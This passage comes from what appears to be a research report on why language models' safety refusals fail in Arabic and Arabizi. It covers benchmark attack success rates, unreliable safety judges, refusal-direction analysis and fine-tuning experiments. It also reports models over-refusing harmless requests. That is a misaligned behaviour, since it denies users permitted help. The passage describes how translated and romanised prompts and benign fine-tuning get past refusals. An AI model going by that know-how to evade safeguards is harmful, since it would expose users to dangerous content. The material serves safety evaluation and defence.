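| Qwen3Guard, counting "controversial" as unsafe | 4.4% | 9.2% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, "unsafe" only | 1.5% | 4.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
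| PolyGuard | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Majority vote of the three | 1.3% | 2.2% | 6.9% |

Karnak's attack success rate ranges from 0.8% to 19.8% depending on how the answers are judged, and under PolyGuard it ranks as the safest of the three models. Abdelnasser and colleagues advise caution with PolyGuard's ranking, which seems right because the classifier found 7% of the unsafe answers. The two Qwen3Guard rows differ in whether "controversial" answers count as failures, and counting them more than doubles the rate for every model.

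Even the ASRs in the top row may be too low. In the human-labelled sample, 67 of the 744 answers that Qwen3Guard passed (9%) were unsafe. That share would probably be smaller in the full test, because the sample deliberately included many answers that at least one classifier had flagged. But Qwen3Guard passed more than 95% of ALLaM's answers, so even a small share of unsafe answers among them would noticeably raise ALLaM's ASR. If 5% of the passed answers were unsafe and, as in the sample, about a fifth of the flagged ones were false alarms, ALLaM's true ASR would be about 8% instead of 4.4%.

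### Why published rates run from under 5% to about 50%

Published safety results for Fanar vary widely, even among tests that all use harmful Arabic prompts. Its share of unsafe answers is 1.0% in ArabicDialectSafety, 9.2% in SalamahBench and 50% in ASAS, the set of attacks that Arabic-speaking testers wrote.

The judge explains part of the gap. ASAS used human raters, but Abed and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a judge. It labelled about 50% of the answers correctly and found about 22% of the unsafe ones. Suppose that people read 100 answers and find half of them unsafe. A recall of 22% means that GPT-4o catches 11 of the 50 unsafe answers. To get 50 labels right in total, it must also pass 39 of the 50 safe answers, which leaves 11 that it wrongly flags:

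| | Unsafe according to people | Safe according to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o labels unsafe | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| GPT-4o labels safe | 39 | 39 | 78 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The published rate would then be 22%, less than half of what people found. The judge would also fail to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones, since it would flag the same proportion of each. This example assumes the 50% refers to a choice between safe and unsafe. If it refers to ASAS's four levels of severity, GPT-4o may have wrongly flagged fewer safe answers, in which case the published rate would be even lower.

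Replacing human raters with GPT-4o could therefore lower a rate of about 50% to about 22%. Most of the remaining gap between 22% and 5% probably comes from the prompts. The ASAS testers tried to break models and kept the prompts that worked best. The writers for ArabicDialectSafety asked plain questions and were told not to include details of how to carry out a crime. Many of their harmful prompts also leave room for a harmless reply. One asks whether to hit someone during a fight or just insult them, and a model can answer safely by advising against both.

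The models also differ. ASAS tested models from early 2025 or before, including GPT-4o and an older Fanar. ArabicDialectSafety included newer ones, such as Fanar v2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may be safer. But it also included models as old as those in ASAS, and one of them, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, gave unsafe answers to only 4.6% of the prompts, so newer models cannot account for most of the gap.

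Automatic judges can report too little harm or too much. GPT-4o missed most of the unsafe answers in ASAS, but it overcounted harmful answers when Ashraf's team gave it detailed checklists. The direction of the error depends on the instructions and the answers as well as on the judge, so researchers cannot safely apply a correction from one test to another.

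## What happens inside the model when a refusal fails

Judges and classifiers see only the text a model produces, and the same unsafe answer can have different causes. The cause matters because it determines the fix. A model that misread the request needs better Arabic, while a model that read it correctly and answered anyway needs better safety tuning. There are five main explanations, each with its own prediction:

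| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model does not understand the request | Many replies are off topic, and harmless requests go wrong too |
| It understands the request but does not register the harm | Harmful and harmless requests look alike inside the model |
| It registers the harm but does not act on it | The two kinds of request look different inside the model, yet it answers both |
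| The tokenizer breaks up the words on which refusal depends | Refusals fail more often where words split into more pieces |
| Safety training contained little Arabic | The forms of Arabic that are rarest in training do worst, and adding examples helps |

A model may fail to understand a request, to register that it is harmful, or to refuse once it has registered the harm, and several of these failures can occur together. Token splitting and a lack of training data are possible causes. "Understand" and "register" are shorthand here for patterns in the numbers a model computes, some of which researchers can measure.

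### Measuring a refusal direction

A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. To find the pattern linked to refusing, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt. They average each group and subtract:

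d = average activations for harmful prompts − average activations for harmless prompts

This difference is a *refusal direction*. Dividing d by its length gives v, which has a length of 1. Any new prompt x then gets a score from its activations h(x):

s(x) = h(x) · v

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. A higher score means the prompt looks more like the harmful group.

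In an invented model with only two numbers per token, harmless prompts average (1, 2) and harmful ones (4, 6). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). Projected onto v, the average harmless prompt scores 2.2 and the average harmful one 7.2. If the model refuses anything above 5, an English request with activations (4, 5) scores 6.4 and is refused. Its Arabic translation might have activations (3, 3) and score 4.2. That is well above the harmless average, so the activations still carry some signal of harm, but the score is below the threshold and the model answers.

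A direction can separate the two groups without affecting refusals. To check, researchers add the direction to the activations while the model runs and see whether refusals increase.

### One direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method in 14 languages, including Arabic. They made a dataset, PolyRefuse, by translating English prompts with Google Translate. They found that the refusal directions for different languages were roughly parallel. When they added the English direction to Google's Gemma 2 9B, its compliance rate on harmful prompts fell to zero in most languages. Directions taken from German and Thai worked about as well.

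These models do not seem to have a separate refusal mechanism for each language. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found from answers alone that models that refused one kind of harmful request mostly refused the others too.

To explain why refusals still fail, Wang's team measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts were in a model's activations. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when prompts are closer to their own group than to the other. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. Harmful prompts that got an answer tended to lie between the two groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that poor separation is a key reason translated jailbreaks work.

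Their figures only partly support this. Llama complied with 83% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba, a Nigerian language, and 3.5% in German, yet its separation score was better in Yoruba (0.32). Gemma's score in English (0.31) was only slightly better than its scores in German, Thai and Chinese (0.28 to 0.29). None of the published scores is for Arabic.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (October 2026), Ivanova found limits to the refusal direction shared across languages. Ivanova extended the test to three more languages using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, which complied with 25% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English direction cut these rates to 1%, 41% and 43%. Directions taken from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect on any language, including their own.

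Ivanova did not test Arabic, but Arabic probably belongs with the languages that share the English direction. In Wang's test, the three main models complied with 4% to 16% of harmful Arabic prompts, below even the Belarusian rate.

### Harm that registers too weakly

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026), from MBZUAI, the university behind Jais, is the most direct attempt to choose between the explanations. It extends PolyRefuse to 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each, and tests Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all small and now old. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten languages with the largest share of Common Crawl, 78.9% in a middle group that included Arabic, and 43.9% in the six with the smallest share.

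Wang's team had given the same harmful prompts to the same three models, so the two studies also show how much the Arabic figures depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues translated the answers into English and used WildGuard. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, then had PolyGuard label their answers again. The table gives the share of harmful Arabic prompts refused, with the number of percentage points by which it trailed English in brackets:

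| Model | WildGuard | GPT-4o-mini | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.9% (4.2) | 79.7% (13.0) | 94.0% (3.2) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% (6.7) | 82.5% (7.0) | 94.4% (1.9) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.2% (3.4) | 93.5% (4.4) | 97.0% (1.8) |

(Several figures are calculations from the published rates.)

Under every judge, each model refused less often in Arabic than in English, but Llama's gap ranged from 3 to 13 points depending on the judge. Part of the difference probably comes from partial answers. Aziz's team told GPT-4o-mini to count a reply as a non-refusal if it gave any of the requested content, even with warnings. Over-refusal cannot explain the Arabic results, since the models refused only 1% to 3% of the harmless Arabic prompts.

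The researchers then built a single direction from the ten languages with the most web text and used it to score prompts in all the others. In most of these languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the weakest results were far better than chance. The models' internal representations therefore contained some information about harm even for prompts they failed to refuse.

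But the scores of harmful prompts had shifted downward, most clearly in the six languages with the least web text, as in the invented example above. Adding the direction restored many of the missing refusals, and languages with less web text needed more of it. The paper's title describes this as a failure to act, but it could equally be described as a failure to register harm strongly enough, because the signal was weaker.

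Two features of the study allow other explanations. The harmful prompts come from jailbreak datasets and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so the two groups differ in subject as well as in harm, and a direction could separate them partly by topic. The judge also counted garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so a model that understood nothing would appear to answer harmful and harmless prompts alike. This could have happened in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, where Qwen scored between 26% and 28% on a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing would give about 25%.

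### A repair using 64 examples

If the harm signal is present but too weak, recalibrating it should restore refusals without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's activations for the ten best-resourced languages, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. When the classifier labels a prompt as harmful, the system strengthens the harm signal before the model answers. A separate step limits refusals of harmless prompts.

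Across the three models and the six languages with the least web text, the average refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful prompts and from about 10% to 12.7% for harmless ones. Scores on the knowledge test hardly changed.

In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures came from prompts that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of the failed prompts harmful, but the model still did not refuse them even with a stronger signal. A weak signal therefore explains most of what the repair could fix in Gemma, but Qwen seems to have a further problem.

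The team did not try the repair in Arabic. The closest test on dialect used IndoSafety, a set of prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages, which native speakers wrote or edited. On these prompts, the repair raised refusals of harmful prompts from 6% to 68% for Qwen and from 15% to 89% for Gemma. Something similar might work for Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic, and writing 64 prompts would take little work. The method needs access to a model's activations, so it suits open-weight models better than closed services.

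### Minionese and romanised Arabic

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) distinguishes detecting harm from refusing. It starts from a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that models represent harm at the end of the user's instruction and refusal just after it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply.

The test has 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench in 18 languages. Each is paired with a harmless version that changes only the harmful phrase, so the two groups are much less likely to differ in topic than in PolyRefuse. The prompts come in four forms: plain translation, translation mixed with English, conversion to another script, and several rounds of machine translation. Ifebi's team tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere.

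The study sorted languages into four tiers by the amount of training data and placed Arabic in Tier 2 with Russian, Korean and Japanese. With plain translation, harmful and harmless prompts stayed clearly separated in Tiers 1 and 2. A simple classifier trained on the activations ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one at least 85% of the time in Tiers 1 to 3, and approached chance only in Tier 4 languages such as Yoruba and Zulu. This makes it unlikely that the models simply fail to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in MSA.

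Ifebi and colleagues describe two ways for a refusal to fail:

- In *subthreshold activation*, the model represents the harm, but too little of that signal lies along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.
- In *semantic recovery failure*, the harm signal collapses before it can reach the refusal mechanism.

Most failures combined a weakened but usable harm signal with an insufficient refusal signal. The team found no case in which the harm signal was adequate and only the refusal mechanism failed. The measurements mostly agree with those in Aziz's paper, although this finding seems to contradict the paper's title. In both studies, the refusal mechanism is intact but receives too weak a signal. The main exception is Qwen's failures after the repair.

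The Arabic result that stands out is Aya's failure to refuse 84% of prompts in romanised Arabic (Arabic written in Latin letters). The researchers call this the attack success rate, but they counted every non-refusal as a success, so the figure gives little information about how many answers were harmful. They filtered out incoherent replies but checked only language, length and valid characters, so a fluent English paragraph on the wrong subject would have passed. Many of Aya's non-refusals may have been off-topic text, as most were in Bin Safi's Arabizi test.

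Ifebi's team attributes the romanised results to a collapsed harm signal. This is plausible but largely inferred, because the paper's main measurements of separation and harm detection all use plain translations. The romanised prompts are also MSA in another script rather than dialect, as in the earlier Arabizi experiments.

A model can refuse a request in romanised Arabic (Arabizi) because it detects harm or because it does not understand the request. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found partly separate directions for refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals due to harm. Adding the knowledge direction led a model to say that it did not know enough, and adding the harm direction led it to cite safety. Measuring these directions could show why a model refused an Arabizi request.

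### Do broken-up words weaken refusals?

Older tokenizers split Arabic words into small pieces. Llama 2 kept only 1.8% of Arabic words whole, compared with 39% for Jais, according to *Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion* (2024). Newer tokenizers split words less, and most of those tested in *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) used between one and two tokens per Arabic word.

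*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) suggests that a model is slower to recognise a word like "poison" or "bomb" as dangerous when the word is split into fragments. This seems reasonable, but it is a hypothesis about the paper's results, which the paper did not measure directly. The closest direct evidence is *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025), which found in mixed Hindi and English that sensitive words contributed less to a safe answer when they were split into unfamiliar pieces.

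Studies of Arabic tokenization mostly measure accuracy. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) counted about 2.4 tokens per word in Arabic and 1.5 to 1.6 in English. But some models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, performed fairly steadily in both languages, so the paper concludes that tokenization does not fully explain the weaker Arabic results. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) found that a larger vocabulary made Arabic tokenization more efficient but did not always make the model more accurate.

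*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared token counts and training data as explanations for why models represent their usual role of helpful assistant more strongly in some languages than in others. The representation was weaker in languages with more tokens per word, but those languages also tend to have less text on the web. When the analysis included both factors, a language's share of web text still predicted the strength of the representation and token count did not. Token count still helped predict how closely the representation resembled the English one. This evidence is indirect because the assistant role is not the same as refusal, but it fits with Zhang's finding that prompts which gained more tokens in translation did not have larger safety gaps.

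*IndicSafe* (2026) also rules out one version of the tokenizer explanation for South Asian languages, because two tokenizers could represent every word in its prompts. This is weak evidence because a tokenizer can represent a word and still split it badly, and the two tokenizers came from different models than the ones the paper tested for safety.

The number of tokens looks like an even poorer explanation for failed refusals in Arabizi. In *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, Boisnard (2026) counted tokens for ten sentences in several forms of Arabic. GPT-4.1's tokenizer produced more tokens for Arabizi than for MSA, but Mistral 7B's produced far more for MSA. Boisnard did not measure refusals.

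*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found a similar dependence on the tokenizer in Indian languages. With the Qwen2.5 tokenizer, romanised text needed only 28% to 75% as many tokens as the same text in its native script. With tokenizers built for Indian languages, romanised text usually needed more tokens than native script. If Arabic follows the same pattern, a general-purpose model may often receive an Arabizi request in fewer tokens than the MSA version and still refuse it less often.

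The kind of tokens a word splits into may matter more than how many there are. An Arabizi word splits into Latin-letter fragments that appear in the training data mostly in English and other European languages, where they are unrelated to the word's Arabic meaning. No published study appears to have tested this by comparing refusals under two tokenizers with the rest of the model unchanged. It also seems that no study has tested whether adding optional short-vowel marks, which changes how Arabic words split, affects refusals. *Fanar* (2025) describes a tokenizer designed around the structure of Arabic words, so Fanar's developers may be well placed to run the tokenizer comparison.

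### The likeliest explanation for MSA

A weakened harm signal best fits the evidence on failed refusals in MSA. The models understand MSA fairly well, their refusal directions are close to the English ones, and harmful prompts remain distinguishable from harmless ones. If the signal is slightly weaker than in English, the models would still refuse clearly harmful requests and let through only borderline ones, which would produce the small gaps that most tests find. This explanation is partly an extrapolation, because the weakening is clearest in languages with much less web text than Arabic.

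Limited Arabic safety training could explain why the signal is weaker, but the total amount of Arabic text online cannot be the whole reason. Japanese has a larger share of Common Crawl, yet all three models Aziz tested refused less often in Japanese than in Arabic. Llama, for example, refused 57% of the time in Japanese and 80% in Arabic. Developers rarely publish which languages their safety data covers, so outsiders cannot check whether that data explains the difference.

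### The likeliest explanation for Arabizi

In Arabizi, the failure seems to come earlier, when the model has to work out what the request means, as the off-topic replies in Bin Safi's test suggest. But Qwen3-4B could often pick out the meaning of requests it did not refuse, and asking models to decode the text first restored many refusals. The models seem able to recover the meaning of many requests but often do not do so before they start to answer, so little of that meaning is available to produce a harm signal.

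Spelling makes the task harder. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026) cites a collection of Algerian comments with 69 Arabizi spellings of *in shāʾ Allāh* ("God willing"), and notes that dropped vowels can make a word ambiguous out of context. A model would need many examples to learn that these spellings mean the same thing, and has probably seen few. Earlier Arabic models trained mainly on MSA and English, according to *Nile-Chat* (2025), and researchers usually treated Arabizi as noise to convert into Arabic script.

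More training data might therefore solve much of the problem. Latin letters are not an obstacle in themselves. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b understood 96% of romanised Bangla items, compared with 79% in Bangla script. To test whether refusals would return once a model reads Arabizi well, researchers could compare its harm signal for Arabizi requests it can decode with the signal for those it cannot.

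## Experiments in tuning Arabic refusals

If refusals fail in Arabic because safety training included too little Arabic, adding Arabic examples should help. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna tested this in August 2026 with 130 training runs on five models: ALLaM 7B, the first Fanar (9B), Llama 3 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. All five models are now old.

The team tested each version of a model on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts from AraSafe, mostly in MSA, and used Qwen3Guard to classify which answers were refusals. Results are written as B/H, where B is the percentage of harmless prompts refused and H is the percentage of harmful prompts refused. Untuned Fanar scored 28.8/74.7, so it refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts and failed to refuse about a quarter of the harmful ones.

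### Training on refusals alone

In the simplest experiment, every training example paired a harmful prompt with a refusal. The prompts came from BeaverTails, an English safety dataset that the team translated into MSA by machine. At each training step, the model processes 32 examples and then adjusts its parameters. The table gives B/H in percent:

| Model | Before | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 30 |
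|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.3 / 86.0 | 30.0 / 92.3 | 99.9 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 |
| Fanar 9B | 29.2 / 74.6 | 46.3 / 87.5 | 96.0 / 99.9 | 96.8 / 100 | 96.8 / 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.4 / 79.9 | 26.5 / 92.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.0 | 9.5 / 72.3 | 15.7 / 85.2 | 37.8 / 95.7 | 82.8 / 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 / 70.0 | 9.4 / 74.2 | 18.4 / 92.0 | 65.6 / 99.7 | 85.4 / 99.8 |

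(The starting values differ slightly from those elsewhere because the team measured them again.)

After ten training steps, or 320 examples, three of the models refused almost everything. The Qwen models took about three times as long to reach that point. Since the right answer in every example was a refusal, a model could do well in training by refusing every prompt.

At step 10, Qwen2.5 7B scored 18.4/92.0, about as well as it did after the more careful training described below. But by step 15 its B had doubled to 38.6%, so a developer would have to stop training at almost exactly the right step.

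### Mixing in helpful answers

Zbib and colleagues then added harmless Arabic prompts with helpful answers, which made up 70% to 95% of the examples, depending on the mix. When 5% of the examples are refusals, a batch of 32 contains fewer than two on average, and a model that refuses everything gets the rest wrong.

For each model, the team chose the run with the lowest B among those with an H of at least 90%:

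| Model | Untuned, B/H | Refusals in the chosen mix | Tuned, B/H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 5% | 16.5 / 92.3 |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 20% | 14.0 / 90.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 5% | 22.0 / 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 5% | 22.6 / 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 5% | 18.6 / 92.4 |

H rose in every model, to between 90% and 93%. B, the refusal rate on harmless prompts, fell in the two Arabic models but more than doubled in the other three. The models' scores started far apart and ended close together, perhaps because the models all learned from similar examples which requests to refuse. If so, the Arabic models improved on both measures mainly because they had refused more harmless prompts to begin with.

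A stricter target would be expensive. Getting ALLaM's H to 95% raised its B from 16.5% to 39.9%, and no Fanar run reached 95%.

These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the best runs and scored them on the same AraSafe prompts. It did repeat the chosen runs twice with different random seeds. Four models stayed above 90% each time, while Fanar averaged 89.95%.

Results for the same mix also varied widely. Five ALLaM runs with 20% refusals ranged from 12.2/83.9 to 25.8/94.7. Some runs had more training than others, so the experiment cannot show which mix is best, even for these models.

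The judge, Qwen3Guard, is another source of uncertainty. Two people labelled 300 answers and settled their disagreements, and Qwen3Guard matched their final labels 88.7% of the time. On a balanced part of that sample, Qwen3Guard's labels gave 16.7/82.0 and the human labels gave 23.3/76.7. If Qwen3Guard made similar errors on the tuned models, their true H may be below 90% and their true B may be higher than the table shows.

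### Preference training and an added filter

The team next applied DPO to the tuned models, using 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, the better answer was always a refusal. For harmless prompts, version 1 compared two helpful answers, and version 2 compared a helpful answer with a refusal, to discourage over-refusal.

In a separate experiment, the team added Llama Guard 3, which does not officially support Arabic, as a filter. All figures are B/H:

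| Model | Tuned | Tuned + DPO 1 | Tuned + DPO 2 | Untuned + filter | Tuned + filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 | 19.4 / 86.7 | 16.9 / 89.2 |
| Fanar 9B | 14.0 / 90.0 | 30.1 / 97.2 | not measured | 5.4 / 82.2 | 22.0 / 93.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 | 14.0 / 81.7 | 18.5 / 89.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 | 10.1 / 72.8 | 14.8 / 82.4 |
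| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.7 / 90.3 | 13.8 / 89.4 | 8.8 / 71.5 | 11.6 / 86.9 |

After DPO, Fanar and Llama refused more of both kinds of prompt, while the Qwen models refused fewer of both. ALLaM's H fell by about four points, and its B barely changed. Version 2 was expected to reduce over-refusal, but its B was within about a point of version 1's in three models and three points higher in Llama. Another Llama run with version 1 ended at 74.8/89.3, although it used the same pairs as the run in the table. The team could not identify the cause from a single run.

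The filter's results are harder to interpret. It helped untuned Fanar, cutting B from 28.8% to 5.4% and raising H from 74.7% to 82.2%, but it lowered H in four of the five tuned models. A filter that only blocks answers could not lower either rate, because the model's own refusals would all remain. The paper does not explain how the team combined the filter's verdict with the model's answer, so these figures are weak evidence of what an ordinary blocking filter would do.

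The team measured a refusal direction in each untuned model and set a threshold on it. For some models, refusing whenever a request's score passed the threshold would have worked better than the model's own behaviour. Qwen2.5 7B would have scored 6.4/83.3 instead of 8.3/69.9, an improvement on both measures. This fits the earlier evidence that models represent harm in MSA requests they fail to refuse.

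### What Fanar's rates would mean in use

AraSafe probably has a much larger share of harmful prompts than most chat services receive. Suppose that a service gets 10,000 prompts and 1% of them are harmful. That makes 9,900 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones. Multiplying 9,900 by B gives the wrong refusals, and multiplying 100 by (1 − H) gives the harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse:

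| Version of Fanar | B/H | Wrong refusals | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 28.8 / 74.7 | 2,851 | 25 |
| Tuned | 14.0 / 90.0 | 1,386 | 10 |
| Untuned, with filter | 5.4 / 82.2 | 535 | 18 |

After tuning, the model refuses 1,465 fewer harmless prompts and 15 more harmful ones. It still refuses about 15 harmless prompts for every harmful one. Compared with the filtered version, the tuned model refuses 851 more harmless prompts and eight more harmful ones. A homework app and a service that moderates extremist forums could reasonably choose different versions.

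Some of the prompts that Fanar does not refuse would still get harmless answers. In the human check, 44 answers to harmful prompts were not effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with some harmful content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user toward something safe. At that rate, tuned Fanar would give clearly harmful answers to about six of the ten prompts it does not refuse.

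The number of wrong refusals may be an overestimate. On a second set of prompts, untuned Fanar refused only 5.8% of the harmless ones in MSA, even though more than half of the harmless prompts were deliberately sensitive. One possible reason is that AraSafe's participants asked for things a chatbot cannot provide, such as live news, and the judge counted Fanar's apologies as refusals.

### Arabizi after tuning

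That second set has 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts, which the team converted from MSA into Egyptian, Levantine, Arabizi and misspelled Arabic. It tested the untuned models on every form and the tuned ones on Arabizi. All figures are B/H:

| Model | MSA, untuned | Egyptian, untuned | Arabizi, untuned | Arabizi, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 10.8 / 94.8 | 31.3 / 95.2 | 45.0 / 70.0 | 43.3 / 74.8 |
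| Fanar 9B | 5.8 / 93.3 | 7.7 / 88.1 | 3.3 / 43.8 | 2.5 / 53.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.0 / 94.3 | 24.8 / 86.7 | 49.6 / 83.8 | 57.1 / 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.0 / 86.2 | 8.3 / 71.4 | 14.6 / 22.9 | 19.6 / 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0 / 88.6 | 7.5 / 73.8 | 8.3 / 30.0 | 11.2 / 43.3 |

Training on translated Modern Standard Arabic raised the refusal rate for harmful Arabizi prompts in all five models, but none reached 90% and three stayed below 55%. Llama had the highest rate, 88.6%, but it also refused 57.1% of harmless prompts. Tuning raised its refusal rate more for harmless prompts than for harmful ones, so it became slightly worse at telling the two apart. Fanar refused far fewer harmful prompts than Llama but was the best at distinguishing them from harmless ones, with a gap of about 51 percentage points between the two refusal rates.

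With only 210 harmful prompts, most of these increases are small compared with the uncertainty. Qwen2.5 7B is the only model whose 95% confidence intervals before and after tuning do not overlap. The judge was also less reliable on Arabizi, agreeing with people 77.5% of the time, compared with 90% on MSA. GPT-4o-mini wrote the Arabizi prompts, and human reviewers found 22 of 30 sampled prompts natural or mostly natural.

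Zbib and colleagues hypothesize that the translated MSA training data may explain the weak transfer. Testing this would require training the same models on harmful prompts that people wrote in Arabizi. Bin Safi's decoding experiment suggests another possible cause. A model that does not work out what an Arabizi request means before answering may gain little from training on more MSA refusals.

ALLaM refused 95% of harmful prompts in both MSA and Egyptian, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10.8% in MSA to 31.3% in Egyptian. Tests without harmless prompts cannot detect this increase. The steady attack success rate that SalamahBench found for ALLaM 2 in dialect could therefore partly reflect a similar rise in over-refusal.

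### How harmless training weakens refusals

Training can also remove refusals unintentionally, even when the examples are harmless. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a version of Llama 3 8B refused 60.6% of harmful English requests before training on 7,473 school maths problems and 16.2% afterwards. The refusal rate of a second version, which the researchers had trained with a method meant to make refusals last, fell from 67.7% to 34.2%.

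The damage can appear in a language that the developer did not train on. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model from Cohere, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, then tested it on MultiJail. The share of Korean answers flagged by the judge, Qwen3Guard, rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, with no clear change in English. The Korean share rose about as much when the training data contained no Korean.

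Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers without knowing which version of the model had produced them. All three found an increase in harmful answers, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the one Qwen3Guard measured. Qwen3Guard had also begun to flag more answers to harmless prompts, so its result probably partly reflected a change in how the model wrote. Zbib's experiments used the same classifier to label refusals rather than harm, but its accuracy may likewise have differed between tuned and untuned models.

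Nikkumbh and colleagues also tested six languages that were not in the training data, including Arabic. Unsafe answers rose by 8 to 12 percentage points in Thai, Javanese and Vietnamese. In Arabic, the refusal rate rose by 1.3 points, or about four prompts out of 291. The Arabic result is mildly reassuring for a company that tunes a model in other languages and also serves Arabic speakers, but it comes from one small model, and the experiment did not test training in Arabic.

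Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, varied the training language itself. They translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight languages, not including Arabic, and trained six small models on one language at a time. The effects differed greatly:

- Gemma 3 1B complied with 30.2% of harmful English prompts before training, 65.5% after training in English and 76.8% after training in Hindi. Gentler training settings still raised the rate to between 37% and 45%.
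- Gemma 3 4B hardly changed in English after English training. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before.
- Llama 3.2 1B became less safe in English after training in Hindi, with compliance rising from 34.5% to 50.5%. In Hindi, its compliance fell from 23.0% to 13.7%.
- Qwen3 0.6B mostly complied less after training, but it also began to refuse harmless requests, so it may simply have become a worse model.

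Detecting both the Portuguese result and Llama's English result requires testing safety in English as well as the new language. Changes in safety did not consistently follow changes in scores on a knowledge test, so general ability was not a reliable indicator of safety.

Teaching a model a new language may carry a similar risk. In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) report that doing so with only harmless data weakened safeguards. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns developers working on African languages that adapting a model without renewing its safety tuning may make it less robust.

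### Adapting an English-centred model to Arabic

The new-language result probably matters less for MSA, which most large models already know fairly well, than for Arabizi or Moroccan Arabic. But the wider problem still applies. Abdelnasser and colleagues describe the safety of current Arabic models as largely inherited from English-centred practice. If a model's refusals come mostly from English examples, Arabic training that disrupts them may leave the model with little Arabic safety tuning to rely on.

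The risk depends on which model the developer starts with. A *base model*, which has only been through pretraining, has no safety tuning to lose. In *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained the base versions of Llama 3 on 100 billion tokens of mixed text, then on 10 billion tokens of Arabic web text that another model had rewritten to correct errors and remove hateful or violent content.

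The 70-billion-parameter model's AraTrust score rose from 60.5% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 522, and the 8-billion-parameter model's rose by one point. In a related experiment on the smaller model, the rewritten text also made answers to provocative prompts less harmful, according to GPT-4. Adapting a model to Arabic therefore does not have to make it less safe. But these were base models, so the experiment cannot show whether a chat model would still refuse harmful requests after the same process.

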